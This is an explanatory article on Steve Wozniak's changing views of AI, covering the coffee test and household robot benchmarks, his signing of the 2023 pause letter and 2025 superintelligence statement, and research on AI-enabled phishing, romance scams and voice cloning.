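# Steve Wozniak on AI risk, the 2023 pause letter and AI-enabled scams

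## Who is Steve Wozniak, and what does he think machines can do?

Steve Wozniak, born in San Jose, California, in 1950, is an American electrical engineer who co-founded Apple with Steve Jobs in 1976. He designed the company's first two computers, the Apple I and the Apple II, the second of which was one of the first mass-produced personal computers to sell well. He stopped working at Apple day to day in 1985 and has since started other companies, supported education projects and spoken often in public about technology. His opinions carry weight because he built computers from the chips up and saw what people did with them, but he has never been an AI researcher and has no special knowledge of how current AI systems work.

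Wozniak has talked about AI in public since at least 2007, mostly in interviews and on conference stages. He signed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models and the 2025 statement against building superintelligence, but the danger he mentions most often is fraud. These positions rest on his view of what machines can and can't do, which has shifted a good deal.

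Three terms recur below. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the broad range of tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Superintelligence is AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

### The coffee test

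Wozniak's most durable remark about AI is that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He made it in mid-2007, when the Brazilian technology magazine IDG Now asked him whether the age of intelligent machines was coming. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from that July, quotes his answer at length. He said the age was coming, but very slowly. A few lines after the coffee remark he went further and said that we would never have artificial intelligence at all, and that anyone's pet was smarter than any computer.

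His reason was that making coffee looks easy only to someone who has already spent 10 or 20 years learning how the world works. A visitor to an unfamiliar house looks around, opens the door properly, takes a wrong turn, comes back, finds the kitchen and works out which object might be the coffee machine. He argued that nobody can program that ability and that it has to come from learning and from watching other people make coffee.

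In the test, a robot must enter a home it has never seen, find the coffee machine, the coffee, the water and a cup, and make coffee. It has to find its way to the kitchen without a map, opening doors and noticing its mistakes. Recognising the machine is harder than it sounds, because it may be a drip brewer, a capsule machine or a pot on the stove, and remembering one model isn't enough to recognise the others. Cameras also give a robot a poor sense of where things are. In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, the roboticist says that even a stereo camera doesn't let a robot build a map of where everything is, while a person using one eye can clear a dinner table.

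The robot then has to find the coffee and cups. They are usually in cupboards, so it has to guess where a household would keep them. Beans and water are also awkward to hold and pour. Finally, the robot has to work an unfamiliar coffee machine and do the steps in the right order, adding water before turning on the heat and placing the cup before the coffee comes out. Errors compound across these steps, so a robot that had a 90% chance of getting each of six steps right, and couldn't recover from a mistake, would serve coffee only about 53% of the time.

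Wozniak offered the example as a reason for doubt, but other people turned it into a goal. In 2012, AGI researchers including Sam Adams and Ben Goertzel proposed it as one of several possible tests of human-level AI. The Queensland Brain Institute, a neuroscience centre in Australia, describes it as a well-known benchmark in robotics research. Wozniak seems to have warmed to that use of it. Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged inventors to build a robot that can walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee, and suggested it as a project for some 15-year-old.

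The blogger at Charcoal Design thought Wozniak's argument was muddled, because a task can be complex without a machine having to learn it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't learn chess as he did. Its programmers did the learning and wrote down the result. Likewise, a robot could walk as soon as somebody understood walking well enough to program it. On this point, Wozniak has turned out to be closer to right than his critic. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a model pretrained on large amounts of data, rather than from hand-written programs for each chore.

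Wozniak's "never" now looks less justified. In January 2024 the American company Figure AI showed a humanoid robot working a capsule coffee machine after training on video of people doing it. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robot that prepares coffee in a busy kitchen and responds to what happens around it. But neither robot had to walk into a stranger's house and work out where everything was, which was the part Wozniak had dwelt on.

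Robots have also become better at long sequences of household work. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a January 2026 company demonstration in which a Figure humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, performing 61 separate actions in four minutes with no human help. But Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that a skill transfers to new surroundings unless someone has shown that it does. By February 2026 they had found such evidence for folding laundry and tidying in homes that were new to the robots, but only fragments for cooking. They list new appliance controls among the problems still open, and an unfamiliar coffee machine presents that problem.

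In two sets of trials from the second half of 2026, robots failed most of their tasks. In *Scaling Manual-Grounded Appliance Manipulation with Data Synthesis and Unified Planning* (2026), a robot arm finished an average of 40% of its tasks across six real appliances, including a coffee machine. GPT-5, a general model, finished about 3% of the same tasks. The robot arm's system had each appliance's manual and a digital model that the researchers had built beforehand, which a guest making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) involved less preparation. A general-purpose Google model controlled a mobile robot in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, without extra training for them. It succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts at coffee preparation. It failed all ten attempts to set up the mug and all ten to press the machine's button, and both successes came in the third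 task.

The most favorable result comes from the manufacturer Figure AI, which reports that its robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes new to them, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field. The company ran the evaluation itself and counted any safety intervention as a failure. The survey also notes that the 1X NEO, another humanoid on sale to consumers, still relies on a remote human operator for most chores. Robots can do most of the separate parts of the coffee test, but less reliably than people expect of a kitchen appliance, and none of these trials tested the whole errand in an unfamiliar house.

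The coffee test is a decent check on claims about household robots, but it is misleading as evidence that AI in general is weak. It measures perception, handling and a good deal of common sense about kitchens. The definition of superintelligence mentions only cognitive tasks, so a system could in principle outthink everyone alive and still fail the test. A robot could also pass the test but be useless at anything else, if a company trained it heavily enough on making coffee in thousands of kitchens.

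### The 2015 remarks about pets

Despite his "never", Wozniak was talking up robotics and artificial intelligence as emerging technologies two months after the coffee interview, according to *Apple Co-Founder Looks to Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Vizard, 2007). By 2015 he no longer doubted that intelligent machines would come. In March of that year he told the Australian Financial Review that computers were going to take over from humans, "no question". In remarks quoted by Cult of Mac, he said that people would build devices to take care of everything for them, and that the devices would come to think faster than people and then get rid of the slow humans so that companies run more efficiently. He asked whether people would end up as gods, as family pets or as ants that get stepped on, and said that he didn't know. Entis, in *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'*,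 set the remarks beside similar warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking.

In May he sounded more resigned than frightened. MacDailyNews (2015) carried a report of a talk in which he dismissed worry about giving machines too much intelligence, on the grounds that "the machines won 200 years ago", when people made them too important. This remark is about dependence, and a town can depend on a steam engine that doesn't think at all. It fits poorly with his March remark, in which the harm came from how fast machines think.

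By late June he was presenting the pet idea as good news. He told a technology forum held by the chipmaker Freescale that machines would become smarter than people and would therefore "realise they need us", according to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*. He said people should want to be the family pet, looked after all the time, and that he had begun feeding his own dog fillet steak and chicken on the principle of doing unto others. Snyder (2015), in *Apple’s co-founder*, quotes him as saying he "got over" his fear and gives his timescale as hundreds of years.

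His change of view doesn't seem to rest on any new fact about computers. In both March and June he expected machines to become more intelligent than people and take charge of them. Only his guess about how they would treat people changed, and the June guess has little support. A more intelligent machine might realize that it needs humans, if it does, but the machines he described in March plainly didn't, which was why they removed humans from the companies. He also conceded more than he seemed to intend with the pet comparison, since a dog gets steak only when its owner feels like buying it. The long timescale was probably more reassuring than the argument.

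Three years later, he had a different reason for calm. In a 2018 interview, which CNN (2023) replayed in May 2023, he said, "No machine sits down and says what should I work on?" He said people assign the tasks, and asked where the job losses were, since people in the United States had jobs. He was talking about employment, but his claim also applies to fears of a machine takeover. If machines never choose their own projects, they are tools, and tools don't take over from people or keep them as pets. When the anchor asked how his thinking had evolved since then, he talked about people who misuse technology and neither defended nor withdrew the claim.

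### Tesla, ChatGPT and later chatbots

Wozniak's harshest verdict on any AI product is about Tesla's self-driving cars. In the same interview with CNN, he said he had believed a promise that a Tesla would drive itself across the country by the end of 2016, and had spent about $50,000 upgrading to the model that was supposed to do it. He also believed a later promise that a newer car with eight cameras would do it by the end of 2017, but said this was "not even close to reality". He said anyone who wanted to study AI gone wrong, and trying to kill its owner at every chance, should get a Tesla. The anchor remarked that Tesla would probably dispute this. Wozniak also said he had never met Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and admired his work on electric cars.

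Wozniak's second date is correct. In October 2016, when Tesla announced cars with eight cameras, Musk said that one would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and the trip did not take place by then. The first date is harder to match with anything Musk said in public. In January 2016 he said that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York. Wozniak may have been remembering a sales pitch or confusing two promises. His complaint is still justified, because Musk did make the promise about the eight-camera car and Tesla missed the date. In 2024 Tesla added "Supervised" to the name of its Full Self-Driving software, which still required an attentive driver.

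He has been less critical of chatbots. In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, he told CNBC he found it impressive and useful, but said it could make horrible mistakes because it did not know what "humanness" is. That May, he said on CNN that he preferred things that are always right to things that are "a little bit unpredictable and flaky". He could imagine AI doing a reporter's job as long as a human was always the editor.

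By 2026 Wozniak's complaints had shifted from AI's errors to the way it writes and answers questions. Rogelberg (2026), in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak admits he’s ‘disappointed a lot’ by AI*, reports a CNN interview from that March in which he said that he doesn't use AI much at all. He finds the AI writing he reads "too dry and too perfect" and wants something from a human being. He also complained that AI misses the point of a question. In an interview the same year, Pictet's *Technology legend Steve Wozniak surveys the IT landscape*, he agreed that AI is artificial but denied that it is intelligent. He told graduating students at Grand Valley State University in Michigan that they have "actual intelligence".

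Wozniak's light use of AI is not unusual among people of his standing. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which nearly 70% used AI at work for less than an hour a week and 28% never used it. But his light use limits what others can learn from his opinions. He is a good source on how AI writing comes across to a reader who values a human voice. He seldom uses the newest systems, though, so he offers less insight into how they handle long tasks than he did into Tesla, whose cars he had driven.

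### Do machines choose their own work?

Wozniak claims that no machine decides what to work on and that AI misses the point of what a person asks. These two claims about ability are specific enough to check against the AI agents of late 2026, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision.

*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a robotics benchmark published in October 2026, bears on both. It puts robots controlled by various AI systems into 50 simulated household layouts built from a real home. In the task discovery part, the robot gets a description of the situation and some facts about the user, but no list of jobs. It has to explore, decide which objects need attention and touch them. Of the robots running only on models trained to produce movements, the best touched 1.7% of the right objects. Robots directed by coding agents, which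 are language models that write and run programs, touched 35% with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 37% with one built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 25% with one built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Those scores are low, but they still contradict Wozniak's 2018 remark as he worded it, because the robots were, in effect, working out what to work on. In another part of the study, the agents also wrote their own control tools, kept the ones that worked and improved over ten rounds of practice. The researchers chose the overall purpose, which was to prepare a dinner or host guests, and the agents filled in the rest. So in these experiments, Wozniak's claim holds for the top-level goal but for almost nothing beneath it. That is less reassuring than his original claim, since a lot can go wrong when a machine picks the jobs needed to fulfil a broad instruction.

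Mao and colleagues also measured how well the agents carry out tasks, and those results support Wozniak's view more. In open-ended scenarios such as tidying a room or getting ready to leave the house, the best system scored 15.4 out of 100 for progress. The planners often gave sensible instructions, but the robot then failed at a physical step, kept retrying it, and ran out of time. When the team moved the GPT-6 Astra agent from simulation to a physical robot on a matched set of scenarios, its score fell from 8.7 to 6.0.

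The same study has a test of "context reasoning", which bears on Wozniak's complaint about missing the point. The robot learns a user's preferences or a rule for sorting waste, then must pick the right drink, snack or piece of rubbish without anyone naming it. The Gemini agent touched the correct object 80% of the time, the Claude agent 60% and the GPT-6 Astra agent 38%. Most of the movement-only models did about as well as guessing. The Gemini agent usually didn't miss the point, then, but a user's experience would depend heavily on which system they had. The test is also narrow. Wozniak's complaint is closer to long answers to vague questions, which are harder to score than choices between objects on a counter.

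His own example on CNN was that an AI doesn't know what he'll feel like eating tonight. A waiter doesn't know that either until he asks. But Wozniak often shifts from what AI can do to what it can feel, and he does so with this example. In the same interview he said that he has emotions and might cry over a story, and he asked whether AI cries. A machine's score for touching the right drink can't settle that question, because it might choose well or badly whether or not it feels anything.

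His argument to Pictet has a similar gap. He says AI isn't intelligent because we don't know how our own brains work, can't decode our memories and can't say what an idea is. If that is true, it is a reason to be unsure whether a machine has ideas, but he treats it as a reason to be sure that it has none. The definitions of AGI and superintelligence concern only what a system can do, not whether it has ideas. Even if he is right that chatbots have no humanness, that doesn't settle how capable they will become or what people will use them for.

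## Why did he sign the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement?

Wozniak says that AI isn't intelligent, yet he has signed at least three open letters about the harm it could do. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, organised the 2023 and 2025 letters and hosted the signatures for the 2015 letter. His stated reasons for signing in 2023 had more to do with the other signatories than with the text.

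### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter, is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key developers. If they couldn't arrange it quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

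The labs and independent experts would spend those months writing shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. FLI also wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic.

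The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably".

| | Pause letter (2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training any system more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
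| Duration | At least six months | No time limit |
| Condition for lifting | No explicit test, though labs were to write audited safety protocols in the meantime | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Enforcement | The labs themselves, then governments | Not specified |

The 2025 prohibition covers less but would be much harder to end. It is also unclear when it would start to apply, because a company could keep training larger models and maintain that each one fell short of superintelligence. FLI's own definition is inconsistent. The statement's context uses "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the launch release, now on FLI's website as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses "most" cognitive tasks, which is a lower threshold.

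In the same release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a generous reading, since the statement's main demand is a "prohibition". It also leaves out the second condition, public acceptance, which even a perfectly safe system might not meet.

The third letter is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which called for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets "beyond meaningful human control". A copy from the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists Wozniak among the notable signatories, alongside Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Its organisers announced it on 28 July 2015, about a month after Wozniak told an audience that robots would keep people as well-fed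 pets. The letter warned that such weapons would be cheap to make and would end up with terrorists, dictators and warlords. It fits his later remarks better than the other two letters do, because the danger it describes comes from people.

### His own reasons

In several interviews in May 2023, Wozniak explained why he had signed the pause letter. *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak isn't scared of A.I* (Pringle, 2023) reports what he told Bloomberg, probably in the interview released as *Apple Co-Founder on AI and Uber CEO on Earnings*. He said he was "less influenced by things I can read but more by people", and that people he trusted "were going in this direction". The remarks Pringle quotes don't identify those people. Musk, the most famous signatory, was probably not one of them, since the two had never met.

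He also gave Bloomberg a reason of his own, based on the history of the internet. He argued that spam would have been almost impossible if the internet's designers had built in a way to identify every user. He would have liked a similar chance to think about AI before it arrived. "We don't really have that chance," he said, but he wanted to take the side of responsibility.

On 2 May, the CNN anchor Poppy Harlow read out the letter's line about an "out-of-control race" and told Wozniak that he was worried. He replied that she had him "a little bit wrong" and that he didn't believe in living in fear. He said people should study a powerful new technology, prepare the public for it and perhaps take steps to keep it from being "too horrible and bad". Later in the interview he admitted he was worried about "people being abused more than anything else".

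Harlow also asked Wozniak whether Google and its competitors should slow down. He praised Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had just left Google and was warning about the technology, agreed that there should be regulation, and asked for labels on AI-generated material, but he didn't endorse the pause. Pringle's article opens by reporting that Wozniak thinks AI "needs to be slowed down", but he doesn't say so in any of the remarks she quotes. The technology critic Paris Marx wrote that Wozniak had called his support for the letter's specific arguments overstated, but in the CNN transcript Wozniak only rejects the word "worried" and doesn't discuss the letter's arguments.

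Wozniak doesn't appear to have publicly explained why he signed the 2025 statement. Hardin's release names him as a "business trailblazer" and quotes about a dozen other people, but not him. In his 2026 interview with Pictet he called AI "the hype of the day", which is consistent with wanting governments to prohibit its most powerful form. A person can find today's products overrated and still not want anyone to build a machine that outthinks everybody, and he had expected such machines to arrive eventually since at least 2015.

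### Signing a pause while saying that nobody can stop AI

Less than two months after signing the letter that asked every leading lab to stop training its next model, Wozniak told CNN's Kaitlan Collins that "there never can be" global regulation of AI. *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says a human needs to be held responsible* (Taylor, 2023) reports that six days later he told the BBC "we can't stop the technology". He wanted regulators to hold big technology companies to account but doubted that they would, because "the forces that drive for money usually win out".

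For the pause letter, this contradiction is smaller than it looks. In his answer to Collins, Wozniak went straight on to people who send spam and steal passwords, and said that "you cannot regulate bad people very well". A pause depended instead on a handful of identifiable companies cooperating for half a year. His remark to Bloomberg about not really having the chance also suggests that he wanted a pause without expecting one.

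The 2025 statement is harder to reconcile with what he had said before. A prohibition with no end date would have to hold in every country with enough chips and engineers to build superintelligence, so it would need the kind of global regulation he had ruled out. He may have changed his mind in the two and a half years between the two, but he hasn't said so.

If he signed because he supported the literal demands, he chose demands that do little about scams, the harm he mentions most. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause didn't apply to systems already on the market, so a scammer could have used GPT-4 throughout. The 2025 statement is even further from his concerns, since its context mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and extinction, but not fraud. Some of the pause letter does match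 what he asks for, particularly its calls for watermarking and liability, and its first question is whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". If the text persuaded him at all, it was probably because of these parts and not the pause.

Wozniak seems to have signed the 2023 letter mainly out of deference to people he trusted, combined with a general wish for more care. The evidence for deference is strongest because he said it himself. FLI didn't require more than that. According to its FAQs, FLI staff wrote the letter with a few outside experts, and the other signatories "only found out about the letter when asked to sign" and didn't have to agree with every part. The only hint of deference in 2025 is that Hinton, to whom Wozniak had deferred on CNN, was among the first to sign.

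If Wozniak signed because people like Hinton and Russell had, then counting him as another expert alongside them partly counts the same opinions twice. His support is better evidence that worry about AI had spread to respected engineers outside the field.

### Objections to a pause

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates rejected the pause within days. In an interview reported by Pringle (2023) in *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*, he questioned who could stop, whether "every country in the world" would agree to stop, and why they should. FLI responds to each point in its FAQs. It argues that only a very small pool of developers could train anything larger than GPT-4, so it was clear who would stop, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Its reason for stopping was that labs might privately welcome a pause but feel unable to take one while their competitors carried on.

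The reply about other countries is the weakest. FLI conceded in the same document that the governance work it had in mind would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause would therefore either end before that work was done or have to be extended, which would give rivals time to catch up. The reply can't be used to defend the 2025 prohibition, which has no time limit.

By May, Gates had another reason to oppose a pause. *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research* (Bove, 2023) reports that he was "scared" of AI in the wrong hands and worried about what "bad guys" could do with the technology during a pause. Wozniak had nearly the same fear but reached the opposite conclusion. Which of them is right depends on whether more powerful models would help defenders more than criminals.

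A different complaint came from researchers whose work FLI had cited in support. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote the 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about the harms of large language models. In a statement of 31 March 2023, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises their position that the harms are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy the systems.

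FLI replied that it also cared about present harms and had supported rules against them, such as the EU's AI Act. That only partly answers the critics, who objected to the letter's emphasis, since its main demand was about future models. Wozniak's concern with people who use AI to hurt others now is closer to the critics' view than to much of the letter he signed.

Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI suggested limiting the computing power used in a training run but gave no number. OpenAI hadn't published how much GPT-4 used, so outsiders couldn't have worked out the exact limit.

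PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the letter had fake signatures, including those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China. FLI blamed an early leak, which let people add names maliciously, and began to verify new signatories. The fake signatures were embarrassing but have no bearing on Wozniak, who confirmed in interviews that he had signed. PC Gamer also reports that the Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, at about €3.5 million. That is a reason to scrutinize FLI's motives, but it doesn't affect the strength of the arguments for a pause.

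Nobody has said who would judge whether the 2025 statement's conditions had been met. The Decoder describes a field in which some researchers focus on existential risks and others dismiss them as exaggerated or even strategic. Such a field may never reach broad consensus, so a conditional prohibition could easily become permanent. On public buy-in, Fortune (2025) reported an FLI poll in which 64% of US adults wanted no superintelligence until it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100, which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent. The 64% figure is a better measure of opposition and is still a clear majority.

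### What happened afterwards

The labs never announced the public, verifiable pause that FLI had asked for, and governments didn't impose one. The Decoder concluded, correctly, that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. Futurism's *Steves Unite* reached much the same conclusion, citing the release of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, but that is poor evidence because a six-month pause would have ended almost two years earlier.

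The letter did get attention. It had over 1,100 signatures by 29 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*), and FLI's site showed 31,810 by August 2026. FLI also credits it with helping UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to press governments on AI ethics. On 30 May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Goudarzi, 2023). The heads of two leading labs were thus willing to sign a warning about extinction, but it didn't oblige them to stop training AI systems.

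Counts of the 2025 signatories differ because outlets counted at different hours, and some counted only well-known names while others counted everyone. At launch, Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* reported more than 800 public figures, while The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 signatories. The Future of Life Institute announced over 15,000 that evening. Its next newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put the total at almost 65,000, and its site showed 134,015 by August 2026. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, called the 2025 signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

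Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk didn't sign the 2025 statement, though Musk had signed the 2023 letter. By late 2026 no government had adopted the prohibition, and FLI had moved on to a multimillion-dollar advertising and lobbying effort for US AI regulation. Even the narrower ban on autonomous weapons that Wozniak supported in 2015 has moved slowly. In September 2026, more than eleven years after he signed, FLI reported that ministers and UN officials were calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty that November.

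## What does he say about AI-enabled scams, and would his remedies work?

The pause letter and the 2025 statement would do little to stop scammers. Wozniak set out his fears about scams, and most of his remedies, in two interviews in 2023, one with CNN on 2 May and the other with Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, on 8 May. The Star's *Steve Wozniak* (2023) reprints the BBC's report of the second interview, and the technology news site TechInformed quotes more of that interview.

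### Passing for somebody else

Wozniak told Kleinman that AI is open to people who "want to trick you about who they are", and that programs like ChatGPT help them because their text "sounds so intelligent". Much fraud depends on this kind of impersonation. A phishing email, for instance, is disguised as a message from a bank or an employer to get the reader to click a link or give up a password. TechInformed adds that security experts had long told people to watch for poor spelling and bad grammar, mistakes that a large language model rarely makes. Such a model also lets a criminal write to victims in Japanese without a translator.

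On CNN he extended the argument to voices. The Republicans had just released an AI-generated advertisement showing a dystopian future under a re-elected Joe Biden, so Kaitlan Collins asked whether he worried about AI's effect on politics. Much of his answer was about fraud instead. He said that scammers could copy a person's voice and use it to take advantage of a mother, that this had already happened, and that there would be a lot more of it. A voice faked this way is a deepfake, a term for audio, images or video made or altered by AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. He complained that nobody was making any changes and that "we're just assuming that the laws we have will take care of it".

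Wozniak said he wasn't political, but agreed that AI could sway people and "make it seem like political truths are there". He added that people are very different, whereas AI tends to broadcast as if "we're all the same".

Eight months later, a political consultant's phone campaign combined Wozniak's two worries. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician had made the audio for $150, using a service that cost as little as $5 a month. The call was closer to the fraud Wozniak described than to political persuasion, because it relied on voters believing that Biden was speaking.

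### How much fraud involves AI?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the best official source on losses in the United States. It covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which began tracking AI as a separate category in 2025. People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime that year. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of this, or 4.3%.

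| Type of crime | All reported losses (millions) | Losses in complaints mentioning AI (millions) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 | $632 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 | $30 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 | $19 | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 | $19 | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 | $10 | 4.8% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 | $893 | 4.3% |

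Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending money, often by posing as an executive or a supplier.

The FBI's AI column counts losses from any complaint that mentions AI, whether or not AI caused them. It could therefore include a victim who put money into a fake AI company run by people who never used the technology. It also misses victims who didn't realise that a voice or profile was synthetic. The bureau says the gap between AI-related and total investment losses demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters hadn't used AI.

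The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the losses people reported. The group seems to have assumed that victims under-report AI fraud at the same rate as other online crime, though nobody knows whether they do.

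Losses to the scam Wozniak described on CNN, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, were just over $5 million. Investment fraud made up 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes fraudsters running thousands of slightly different conversations at once and promoting fake investment clubs with synthetic videos of celebrities and chief executives. Wozniak knew about the celebrity version because he had sued YouTube over scam videos that used his image. His general warning about impersonation fits these figures well, but the cloned-voice scam he described accounts for very little of the money.

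### Do AI-written messages and cloned voices fool people?

Experiments support Wozniak's claim that AI makes tricking people easier, but fluent writing seems to be a smaller part of the reason than he thought. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested spear phishing, in which the sender tailors each email to its recipient, on 101 participants divided into four groups. Of those who received ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails tailored by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails with some human help. The groups averaged about 25 people, so the small difference among the last three isn't meaningful, but the gap between them and the first group is large.

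*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger test, run on about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Generic phishing emails had a click rate of 3.9%, with no real difference between those written by a person and those written by a language model. The rate rose to 10.0% when a model searched the web for each person's email address and used what it found, and to 24.2% when researchers tailored the emails by hand.

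So better prose alone gained the attackers nothing in that experiment, although the comparison doesn't isolate spelling, because the human-written generic emails came from real campaigns and may have been fluent too. AI tailored emails cheaply, at about $0.03 each, which is the opposite of Wozniak's complaint that it treats everybody as the same. The two studies disagree about whether AI matches a skilled human, but Czybik's team used only freely available models and the first five search results for each person, and they regard their result as a lower bound. The difference may matter little to a criminal with thousands of targets, since no human could research them all at that price.

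Tailoring can also backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working Americans phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with increasing amounts of detail about their jobs. With each of the three increases in detail, the odds that a participant said they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling overall. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did requests that arrived through an unusual channel. The participants knew the emails were fake, so the study measured stated intentions rather than real clicks.

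Language models may have a greater advantage in long conversations. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with a human and an AI agent, believing both were human. The AI's requests had a compliance rate of 46%, compared with 18% for the human operators, and participants trusted the AI more. The sample is tiny, but the team also interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations, mostly trafficked workers, and found that these operations already used language models widely. At one compound they mapped, 87% of the staff did the early conversational work that AI could most easily take over.

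For voices, the best evidence comes from Barrington and colleagues, who cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service and tested 604 listeners. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When a real clip was paired with a clone of the same speaker, they said yes about 80% of the time. The second group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI. They identified the clones correctly 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. These listeners were expecting fakes, but a parent answering the phone usually isn't.

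The listeners didn't know the speakers, however, whereas a mother knows her child's voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone which fools strangers may be less convincing to close friends or partners, who remember the voice in much more detail. That is plausible, but familiarity isn't a reliable defence. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who knew a professor recognised a clone of his or her voice in only 37% of cases. That experiment didn't test parents listening for their own children, so how well they would do is still unknown.

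### Labels on AI output

Wozniak told the BBC that AI content should be clearly labeled, and that the world's media had a responsibility to make sure it was. On CNN he connected labeling to his dislike of unpredictable output, which has little to do with crime.

European law now requires much of this. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty, according to Sidley, another law firm. Ropes & Gray note that companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European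 Commission has published a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply.

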